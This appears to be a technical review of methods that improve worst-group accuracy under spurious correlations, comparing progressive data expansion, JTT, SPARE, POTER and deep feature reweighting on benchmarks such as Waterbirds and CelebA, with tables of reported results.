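| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 87.8% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.7% | 71.5% | 78.8% | 86.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the warm-up, which is just subsampling. In the PDE paper's own runs, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% on Waterbirds, so the warm-up accounts for 16 of the 20 points PDE gained. The expansion stage added 4.3 points on Waterbirds, 3.2 on CelebA and 3.8 on CivilComments. Average accuracy hardly changed on the image datasets but rose by 7.5 points on CivilComments.

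They also varied the two main settings of the expansion stage on Waterbirds.

| Images per expansion | Learning rate during expansion | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001 | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 89.5% | 92.1% |

Adding 50 images at a time lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points and raised average accuracy by one point. The theory predicts this direction, since larger additions unbalance the data sooner. If images were drawn equally from the three remaining groups, expansions of 50 would use up the landbirds on water after about eight rounds, and expansions of 10 would do so after 38.

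The learning rate matters more. At 0.01, the same rate as in the warm-up, worst-group accuracy was 85.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which is no better than the 86.0% after the warm-up. On Waterbirds, the expansion stage helped only with a lower learning rate. All three lower rates worked, and their worst-group accuracies differed by less than a point. On CelebA, however, the command that Deng and colleagues published with their code does not set a lower rate for the expansion stage.

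Part of PDE's accuracy comes from data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.3% to 88.9%, and average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.5%.

### How much data does PDE add?

Deng and colleagues describe the expansion as continuing until the run uses all the training data, but their figures imply that the best model comes long before that. For Waterbirds, they report that the mean time to the best checkpoint was equivalent to 8.9 passes over the full training set.

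- The warm-up processes 140 × 224 = 31,360 images, or 6.5 full passes.
- By 8.9 passes, the run has processed about 42,700 images, which leaves 11,300 for the expansion stage.
- The $k$th expansion processes 10 × (224 + 10$k$) images. The first four come to 9,960 and the first five to 12,700.

The best checkpoint therefore comes during the fifth expansion, when PDE has added 50 images. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 20 to 80 images. Adding all the remaining images would take 458 expansions, but Deng and colleagues' Waterbirds training curves end at epoch 300, after at most 16 expansions.

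The same calculation for the other datasets gives similar results.

| Dataset | Warm-up set | Best checkpoint, in full passes | Examples added by then | Share of training set in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 224 | 8.9 | about 50 | 5.7% |
| CelebA | 5,548 | 0.7 | about 50 | 3.4% |
| CivilComments | 13,705 | 2.1 | about 3,600 | 6.4% |

On CivilComments, even the full schedule of 108 epochs would add only about 14,000 comments, bringing the total used to 10% of the training set.

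In practice, PDE is close to subsampling with a short second phase. The network never trains on anything like the original imbalance, which helps explain why the additions do so little harm. If PDE draws equally from the three remaining groups, the 274 Waterbirds images include about 145 (53%) whose background agrees with the label. In the example with $\beta_c$ = 0.5, the spurious feature's coefficient on this set is 0.06, about half of the core feature's 0.125, whereas on the full data it is 0.9.

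It is less clear why the expansion stage improves accuracy. The CelebA result is hard to attribute to new data, because 50 photographs make up less than 1% of the set in use, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Some runs may have reached their best checkpoint before the first addition, since one standard deviation below the mean time to the best checkpoint falls within the warm-up. The gain could come from further training, from choosing the best of many checkpoints or, on Waterbirds, from the lower learning rate. The ablations do not include a run that continues on the warm-up set alone with the same learning rates and number of steps, which would separate these effects from that of the new data.

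The closest comparison is a baseline that Deng and colleagues trained only on the warm-up set. It reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, with standard deviations of about 2 points. PDE's lead over this baseline suggests that something in the second phase helps, but Deng and colleagues do not report whether they also lowered the baseline's learning rate late in training.

### Is momentum the reason?

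Deng and colleagues attribute the success of the expansion stage to momentum. With momentum, the optimiser follows a running average of gradients,

$$g \leftarrow \gamma g + (1-\gamma)\nabla L,$$

where γ is below 1. After the warm-up, this average points towards the core feature. Deng and colleagues argue that it keeps strengthening the core feature when new data arrive, so that the spurious feature cannot catch up.

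They take the idea from Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, who study data in which every example contains the same feature but a few contain it only weakly. A network trained with gradient descent learns the feature from the clear examples. The gradients from those examples then fade, and the network memorises the noise in the weak ones. With momentum, the older gradients still point towards the feature, so the network learns to recognise it in the weak examples too. In an experiment on small photographs, Jelassi and Li made a tenth of the images harder by shuffling their colour channels. Test accuracy on such images was 53.3% with momentum and 34.8% without.

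PDE's setting differs from Jelassi and Li's. Their data have no spurious feature competing with the real one. Their theorem requires a large learning rate, gradients computed on the full dataset, and a γ so close to 1 that the average retains gradients from many earlier steps. In their experiments, momentum did not help with tiny batches, and the combination of batch normalisation (a rescaling step inside the network) and data augmentation inhibited its benefit for small and medium batches. On Waterbirds, PDE trains a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and data augmentation in batches of 64, and uses a low learning rate during the expansion.

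The average also retains old gradients only briefly. With γ = 0.9, a common default used in the synthetic experiments, a gradient's weight in the average falls to 1.5% of its original size after 40 steps. On Waterbirds, a single expansion lasts 40 steps, so the warm-up gradients would have almost no weight left before the second expansion. The newer gradients that replace them can still favour the core feature, but only because the data are still nearly balanced or the network has already learned that feature.

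The synthetic experiments allow a direct test, because Deng and colleagues varied both momentum and the speed of expansion. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| After the warm-up | Momentum kept | Momentum reset to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data added gradually | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| All data added at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |

Resetting the momentum during gradual expansion lowered accuracy by half a point, while adding all the data at once lowered it by 19 points. The half-point difference is uncertain because the same PDE experiment is listed at 94.3% in the appendix and 93.0% in the main table. Momentum had a larger effect when all the data was added at once, where it changed accuracy by 6.5 points. This fits the idea that momentum can protect the core feature from a sudden change, but PDE is designed to avoid such a change.

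The warm-up has the largest effect in this table. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on these data, while a warm-up followed by all the data at once, without the old momentum, reached 67.7%. The rule about $A x_0$ may explain this. In the earlier example, the spurious feature has a product of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the full data. The core feature, with $A$ = 0.125, has a larger product if the warm-up has raised it from 0.1 to more than 0.72. This advantage is in the weights, so resetting the momentum does not remove it. Adding data in small amounts helps further by keeping the spurious feature's $A$ low.

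On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy quickly declined when Deng and colleagues reinitialised the optimiser after the warm-up, which they interpret as the network picking up the spurious feature. They show this in a plot of training curves, without final accuracies, and do not say whether the new optimiser kept the lower learning rate. If it went back to 0.01, the learning rate could explain part of the decline, because that rate also gave poor results with the momentum intact. So momentum may matter on real images, but the evidence for gradual expansion is stronger.

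### What PDE requires

PDE needs group labels for the training set, to build the warm-up set and draw additions evenly, and for the validation set, to choose the checkpoint. The smallest group must also be large enough to learn from. The 56 waterbirds on land were enough with a pre-trained network, but a smallest group of five would limit the warm-up set to 20 images, unless the user accepts some imbalance, as on CivilComments.

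Progressive data expansion has more settings than plain subsampling: the length of the warm-up, the number of examples per expansion, the interval between expansions and the lower learning rate. The published values vary widely between datasets, with warm-ups of 16 to 140 epochs on the image datasets alone, and the theory does not cover how to choose them. Deng and colleagues list these settings as a limitation, along with the theory's restriction to two classes and a simple network.

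Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested PDE on new data in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*. They report that PDE reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.4% on photographs of cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds, and 90.7% on coloured handwritten digits. Their figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those of Deng and colleagues because they copied published results where these existed, so those figures are not a replication.

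## How does a second training run replace group labels?

Group-balanced sampling, GroupDRO and PDE all need a group label for every training example. JTT instead uses the mistakes of an ERM model. If that model relies on the background, it misclassifies many waterbirds on land, so its errors indicate which examples need more weight.

### The algorithm

JTT has two settings of its own, the number of epochs $T$ and the repetition factor λ.

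1. Train an identification model $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the error set, which contains every training example that this model gets wrong:
$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on this set with ERM, which minimises
$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

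Training of the identification model must be limited, because an overparameterised network eventually fits every training example and leaves the error set empty. Liu and colleagues used $T$ = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, $T$ = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and $T$ = 2 and λ = 6 on both MultiNLI and CivilComments. Training of the final model must also be limited, as is generally the case with upweighting. On Waterbirds, they trained both models with a weight decay of 1.

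JTT replaces group labels only in the training set, and still uses them in the validation set to choose its settings by worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set includes 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM performs worst, but they make up only 19.1% of the set. These percentages imply that the set has about 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues also compare each group's share of the error set with its share of the training data, which gives approximate counts for the other groups.

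| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of group caught | Share of error set | Share of final training set (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 37% | 26% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% | 19% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 53% | 48% |

The identification model is mediocre at detecting images with a misleading background. It detects 117 of the 240, and more than half of the images it misclassifies show waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

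The last column suggests why JTT works anyway. In the final training set, the background agrees with the label in 61% of images, down from 95%. Waterbirds now make up 68% of the images on water and 56% of those on land, so a classifier that uses only the background can do no better than predicting "waterbird" every time.

The waterbirds on water help maintain this balance. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points, to 80.7%. If λ stayed at 100, the removal would have reversed the correlation, because 87% of the images on water would then show landbirds.

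Overcorrection may also explain why perfect detection did worse than JTT. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly the examples whose spurious feature disagrees with the label. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. In CelebA, this rule upweights non-blond women, who are already the largest group.

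The particular images seem to matter less than their groups. Replacing every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. However, this is a weak test for waterbirds on land, because the error set contains 49 of that group's 56 images, and any random selection of 49 would include at least 42 of the same ones.

A coarser swap did more harm, clearly lowering worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues replaced the error-set images whose background matches the label with random images that also have matching backgrounds, regardless of class. The drop is consistent with group composition being important, since 140 such images drawn at random would include about 108 landbirds on land, compared with 4 in the error set.

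The error sets of the other datasets have a different makeup. On CivilComments, toxic comments make up about 96% of the error set, which includes nearly all of the toxic comments in the training data. JTT is then close to upweighting the toxic class, and λ = 6 raises that class's share of the training data from 11% to roughly 40%. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set are blond women, though it also includes 94.7% of the blond men. Detection is weakest on MultiNLI, where the worst group makes up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set.

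### Why not update the weights continuously?

Other methods also upweight difficult examples without group labels, but change the weights throughout training. CVaR DRO minimises the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss of the fraction α of examples with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1.$$

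If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this quantity is at least as high as the average loss of any group. Lowering it therefore limits every group's average loss without identifying the groups.

Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues (2020), trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased towards easy examples. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

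$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q < 1.$$

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. With $q$ = 0.5, an example with $p$ = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient, while one with $p$ = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The biased network thus concentrates on what it already gets right. The other network weights each example by

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

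where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased network and the debiased one. If the debiased network's loss is 0.5, an example with a biased loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a biased loss of 0.05 gets 0.09.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods' worst-group accuracy. They tuned every method on group-labelled validation data and took most of the GroupDRO results from Sagawa and colleagues.

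| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Share of the ERM–GroupDRO gap that JTT closes | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |

JTT closes an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO, but its average accuracy is 4.2 points lower than ERM's. The 95% on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks because simple class balancing also comes close to GroupDRO there, as Liu and colleagues note.

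An experiment on Waterbirds tested whether keeping the error set fixed matters by recomputing it from the final model's errors at regular intervals, with the settings retuned each time. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20. With updates every 30 and 50 epochs, it was 86.8% and 88.6%, at least as good as with a fixed set. Frequent updates therefore reduce worst-group accuracy, while occasional ones seem harmless.

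CVaR DRO updates its selection at every step. Its best α on Waterbirds was 0.2, which selects 959 images, so waterbirds on land could make up at most 6% of them. At some points in training, the selection included only about 20% of that group. On CelebA, the best α selected about as many photographs as there are blond men, but included only 13% of the blond men. Liu and colleagues leave the cause of the instability open. One possible reason is that extra weight lowers an example's loss, which removes the example from the selection, and its loss can then rise again.

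### Can early training tell the groups apart?

JTT assumes that a network learns the spurious feature before the core feature. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove a version of this for a wide two-layer network. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple patterns before complex ones. At the start of training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to its output grows in proportion to

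$$\text{core: } \|v_c\|^2\, \frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \|v_s\|^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ are the strengths of the two features, $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of its examples with spurious feature $s$, and $c'$ is the other class.

In an image of a waterbird on land, the bird and the background point to opposite labels, and the Waterbirds counts give them factors of 0.23 and 0.72. The network gets the image wrong unless the bird's squared strength is more than 3.1 times the background's. For a landbird on water, the factors are 0.77 for the bird and 0.18 for the background, so the network gets the image wrong only if the background's squared strength is more than 4.2 times the bird's. This fits the error set, which contains 87.5% of the waterbirds on land but 37% of the landbirds on water. The match is only suggestive,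 because the theorem describes the first steps from random weights and JTT used a pre-trained network.

Yang and colleagues turn the theory into a method called SPARE. After one or two epochs, it clusters the examples in each class by the network's outputs. It then trains on mini-batches that oversample the small clusters. Because SPARE compares examples only within a class, a general tendency to predict the larger class should affect it less than it affects JTT.

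SPARE still has two stages, but detection takes only an epoch or two and the sampling does not lengthen later epochs, so the whole process takes about as much compute as one ordinary run. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT in the same study. Most of the gain on Waterbirds seems to have come from how SPARE samples rather than from better detection, because applying JTT's repetition to SPARE's clusters gave only 86.2%.

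The epoch of detection matters more when there are several spurious features. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the label. When JTT used errors from epoch 1, its accuracy fell by 8 points on cars with an unusual background and 13 points on cars with an unusual object. With errors from epoch 2, the drops were 23 and 5 points, so the later epoch reduced the object bias but increased the background bias. SPARE's accuracy fell by only 5 and 3 points.

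### When early errors are misleading

Early detection becomes harder if the spurious feature takes longer to learn. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, using two versions of SpuCoSun, an image dataset from their benchmark. In one version, the spurious feature varies more, so networks learn it later, though still before the core feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for methods including EIIL (Creager and colleagues, 2021). EIIL uses a first model to find the split of the data that most violates an invariance condition, then runs GroupDRO on the resulting groups.

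| Method | Spurious feature learned early | Spurious feature learned later |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 64.4% | 69.9% |

ERM and group-balanced sampling both did better with the later feature, so it does not make the task harder in general. JTT lost 7.7 points and SPARE lost 4.1, probably because of poorer detection, though JTT was still far ahead of ERM. EIIL did not lose accuracy, so not every method that infers groups from a first model has this weakness.

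Sometimes there may be no good time to collect errors. Qiu and colleagues studied staircase functions, which are sums of products where each term includes one more input than the last. Networks learn these functions one term at a time. When the core and spurious features both had this form, networks learned them concurrently, so the errors at any point in training can include majority examples that depend on terms not yet learned. Qiu and colleagues report that methods based on early errors can fail completely in this setting.

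Wrong labels cause a more practical problem. When a restrained model classifies a mislabeled image correctly, its prediction doesn't match the label, so the image enters the error set and JTT repeats the wrong label λ times. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Oh and colleagues (2022) on Waterbirds with randomly flipped training labels. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 56.5% with 10% of the labels flipped, to 6.0% with 20% and to 2.7% with 30%.

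This collapse is unsurprising because flipping 10% of the labels affects about 480 images, almost twice as many as the original error set contains. GroupDRO also did worse in Jo and colleagues' own runs, but still reached 52.2% with 30% of the labels flipped.

### Mixing images instead of repeating them

Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, in *Just Mix Once*, keep JTT's error set but replace the repetition. Their method pairs an example $h_i$ from the error set with an example $h_j$ of the same class from outside it, and trains on the blend

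$$h_{\text{mix}} = a\,h_i + (1-a)\,h_j,$$

with the shared class as its label. The $h$ can be the images themselves or a network's internal features, and the method draws the proportion $a$ at random. In Waterbirds, many blends combine a waterbird on land with one on water, which makes the background a less reliable cue.

Despite its name, the method still trains twice. On Waterbirds, it collects errors after 40 epochs and then runs a second phase of up to 200 epochs. It doesn't need an enlarged training set or a tuned λ. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.5% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.5% on MultiNLI, slightly better than JTT on the image datasets and equal to it on MultiNLI.

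Blending, unlike repetition, still works well when minority examples are identified more accurately. When the true minority examples replaced the error set, Just Mix Once, which blends examples, reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while JTT, which repeats them, reached 75.9% and 57.2%.

Giannone and colleagues also measured how the Waterbirds error set changes with $T$. Between epochs 20 and 60, the number of minority images in the set, those with a misleading background, barely changed, from 107 to 110, while the number of other images fell from 290 to 128. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 67.5% with the set from epoch 20 and 86.7% with the set from epoch 60, so a poorly chosen $T$ can eliminate JTT's advantage over ERM.

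### Computing the weights without a first model

Jo and colleagues avoid the identification run. Their method, POTER, computes weights by comparing the training images with a small reference set that has group labels, then trains one model with those weights.

1. Take the 599 validation images whose background disagrees with the label as the reference set.
2. Convert all images into features $\phi(x)$ with a pre-trained ResNet-50 that has had no training on Waterbirds.
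3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution:
$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, \|\phi(x_i) - \phi(x'_j)\|^2.$$
Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from training image $i$ to reference image $j$. Every training image sends out an equal amount, and every reference image receives an equal amount.
4. Compute a score $f_i$ for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more probability.
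5. Give each image a weight in proportion to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where τ controls how unequal the weights are. Then rescale the weights so that both classes have the same total, and cap the largest ones.
6. Train with ERM, drawing images in proportion to their weights.

Step 3 is an optimal transport problem, and the scores in step 4 are its dual potentials. In practice, Jo and colleagues add a term that makes the problem faster to solve. Once the features were available, computing the scores took 0.07 seconds on Waterbirds and less than five seconds on every dataset they tried.

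The average weights come close to those that true group labels would give.

| Group | POTER's average weight | Weight by true group size |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 6.32 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 10.19 | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1.87 | 1.1 |

With these weights, the background agrees with the label in about 64% of draws, similar to JTT's 61%. Weights also vary within a group. For example, a waterbird in front of both water and land gets more weight than one on open water.

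Optimal transport limits the total weight that training images can get from each reference image, and this limit is essential. When Jo and colleagues instead weighted images only by their distance to the nearest reference images, any number of training images could gain weight from the same reference image, and worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER.

POTER reached 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments. In the same comparison, JTT reached 83.8% on Waterbirds, 81.5% on CelebA and 69.3% on CivilComments, but Jo and colleagues took many baseline results from earlier papers. POTER also used data augmentation on the image datasets, while Liu and colleagues did not, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

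POTER's advantage is much larger under label noise. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped, it still had a worst-group accuracy of 85.3%. A landbird mislabeled as a waterbird looks unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight instead of a high one. This protection depends on a validation set with mostly correct labels.

POTER is a train-once method, but it uses validation group labels to set the weights, while JTT needs them only for tuning. POTER does not need many labels, since it reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the reference set, about 60 images. A version without any group labels, which used the whole validation set as the reference, reached 89.3%. The label-free result may not carry over to other data, because the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced.

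### Detecting groups after training

Two recent methods look for minority examples in a fully trained model, so they do not have to choose an early epoch. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compare each example's features with the average features of each class. If an example lies closer to the average of another class, they treat it as a minority example. In their simplified model, this works if

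$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1,$$

where ρ is the share of examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label and $B$ is the strength of that feature relative to the core feature. With the 95% agreement in Waterbirds, the squared strength must exceed 1.11. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases. It corrects the features and the classifier in seconds, without retraining the rest of the network.

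Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs every training image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The idea is that predictions based on a shared cue, such as the background, stay the same after blurring, whereas memorised predictions for the exceptions should change more easily. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

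Kumar then split each class into images with changed and unchanged predictions, and retrained from the original pre-trained weights, sampling equally from the four sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling by the true groups. The remaining gap is plausible because the background still agrees with the label in about 78% of draws, compared with 50% under true group balancing. The experiment covers one dataset with one random seed, and Kumar did not run JTT or SPARE under the same conditions. Kumar also tested only one blur setting, so a user without group labels has little guidance for choosing it.

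## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

JTT uses its first model only to find difficult examples and then trains a new network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the first model and replaces only its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that replacing the last layer is enough because ordinary training already learns the core features but gives them the wrong weights.

### Good features, badly weighted

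The last layer of a network is a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers $z$, the features, and the last layer computes a score $w \cdot z + b$. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, another is +1 for water and −1 for land, and $b = 0$. With weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network classifies it as a landbird. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the same features give a score of 0.8, and the network classifies the bird correctly.

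To see whether real networks resemble this example, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Normal test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
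| Background matches the label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the label | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was given no birds on the wrong background during this training, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. The result was similar when the task was to recognise the background and the bird was the spurious feature. The network's output for a whole image was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-feature example.

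These networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have recognised birds. A second experiment therefore used small networks with random starting weights. The top half of each image showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, a new linear classifier could predict the core feature from the network's features almost as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone.

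The evidence is weaker when the top and bottom halves of the training images always agree. The original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while a new classifier trained on their features did well on digits and clothes. But features from a network trained on only the top digit also gave 92.5% on the bottom digits and 92.1% on the clothes. Features from networks trained on both halves were clearly better only for digits, where they gave 99%. The network may therefore learn little about the core feature when the correlation is perfect and the core feature is hard to learn.

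### How DFR works

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set.
2. Run a group-labelled dataset, usually the validation set, through the network and record the inputs to the last layer. A ResNet-50 gives 2,048 features per image. Rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Subsample this dataset by group, which leaves 4 × 133 = 532 images of the Waterbirds validation set.
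4. Fit a logistic regression to these $m$ examples, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:
$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w\cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|, \qquad y_i = \pm 1.$$
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and use the average of the ten sets of weights as the new last layer.

The only setting to tune in the second stage is λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the validation set, chose λ by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

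The penalty matters because 2,048 features can fit 532 images in many ways. It sets many weights to zero, which removes features that contribute little. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging helps because each balanced subset leaves out most of the larger groups. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% with one fit to 88.6% with the average of three.

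Retraining more layers on the balanced data did not help. Retraining the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as retraining one, and retraining the whole final block of layers reduced accuracy on both image datasets. The first model does not have to be robust. DFR raised one Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

Waterbirds is nevertheless a poor test of what ERM learns from the training set. DFR reached 88.7% with ImageNet features and no ERM training on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet pretraining, it reached only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. CelebA gives better support for the claim, since DFR reached 85.0% with a network trained from scratch on CelebA, compared with 73.1% with ImageNet features alone.

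### Why the examples should be new

DFR can also take its balanced subset from the training set, but this usually works less well. The last column of the table shows a variant that removes the minority groups from the first stage and uses them only to retrain the last layer. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM | Last layer retrained on training data | On validation data | On training data, minority groups held back |
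|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.5% |

The Waterbirds comparison between training and validation data is not quite fair, because the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56. The CelebA comparison is more convincing, because the new examples in the validation set gave the better classifier even though they include only 182 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set. Holding back the minority groups also helped on three of the four datasets, the exception being Waterbirds, although Kirichenko and colleagues say it helped on all four.

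The likely reason is that the first stage has already fitted the training examples. If the network has memorised an image of a waterbird on land, its features may separate that image from the landbirds in a way that does not generalise to other waterbirds on land. A new last layer can rely on that separation and again do badly on the test set. Plots of the Waterbirds features support this explanation. The features of the minority groups shifted between the training and test images, but not between the validation and test images.

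Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found a larger effect. They trained the features on 70% of the training set and used GroupDRO to retrain the last layer on the other 30%. Compared with using the same examples for both stages, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.2% to 89.6% on Waterbirds, from 69.2% to 90.6% on CelebA and from 67.9% to 77.9% on MultiNLI, but only from 67.6% to 68.6% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, retraining with about 17 new examples of waterbirds on land worked better than reusing all 56 in the training set.

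### Does new data help without better balance?

LaBonte and colleagues (2023) reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data could improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups were as unbalanced as in the training set, but they could not explain why. Hill and colleagues (2025) first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. Large groups dominate that average, so the first classifier would favour them. Features of held-out examples would not collapse, so logistic regression on them might find a maximum-margin boundary that ignores the spurious feature.

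They measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within the classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between the class averages, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. The measure goes to zero under complete collapse. It stayed well above zero on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. In an earlier workshop version with smaller networks, Hill and colleagues did see partial collapse on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but it was not complete by the time training normally ends.

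The second half of the hypothesis also failed. The retrained layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

They instead support a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data have a better group balance. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in each stage, and kept the amount of data in each stage fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM models on the data that the other models held out. Retraining gave clear gains only when the second stage was better balanced than the first, and it reduced worst-group accuracy when the second stage was less balanced.

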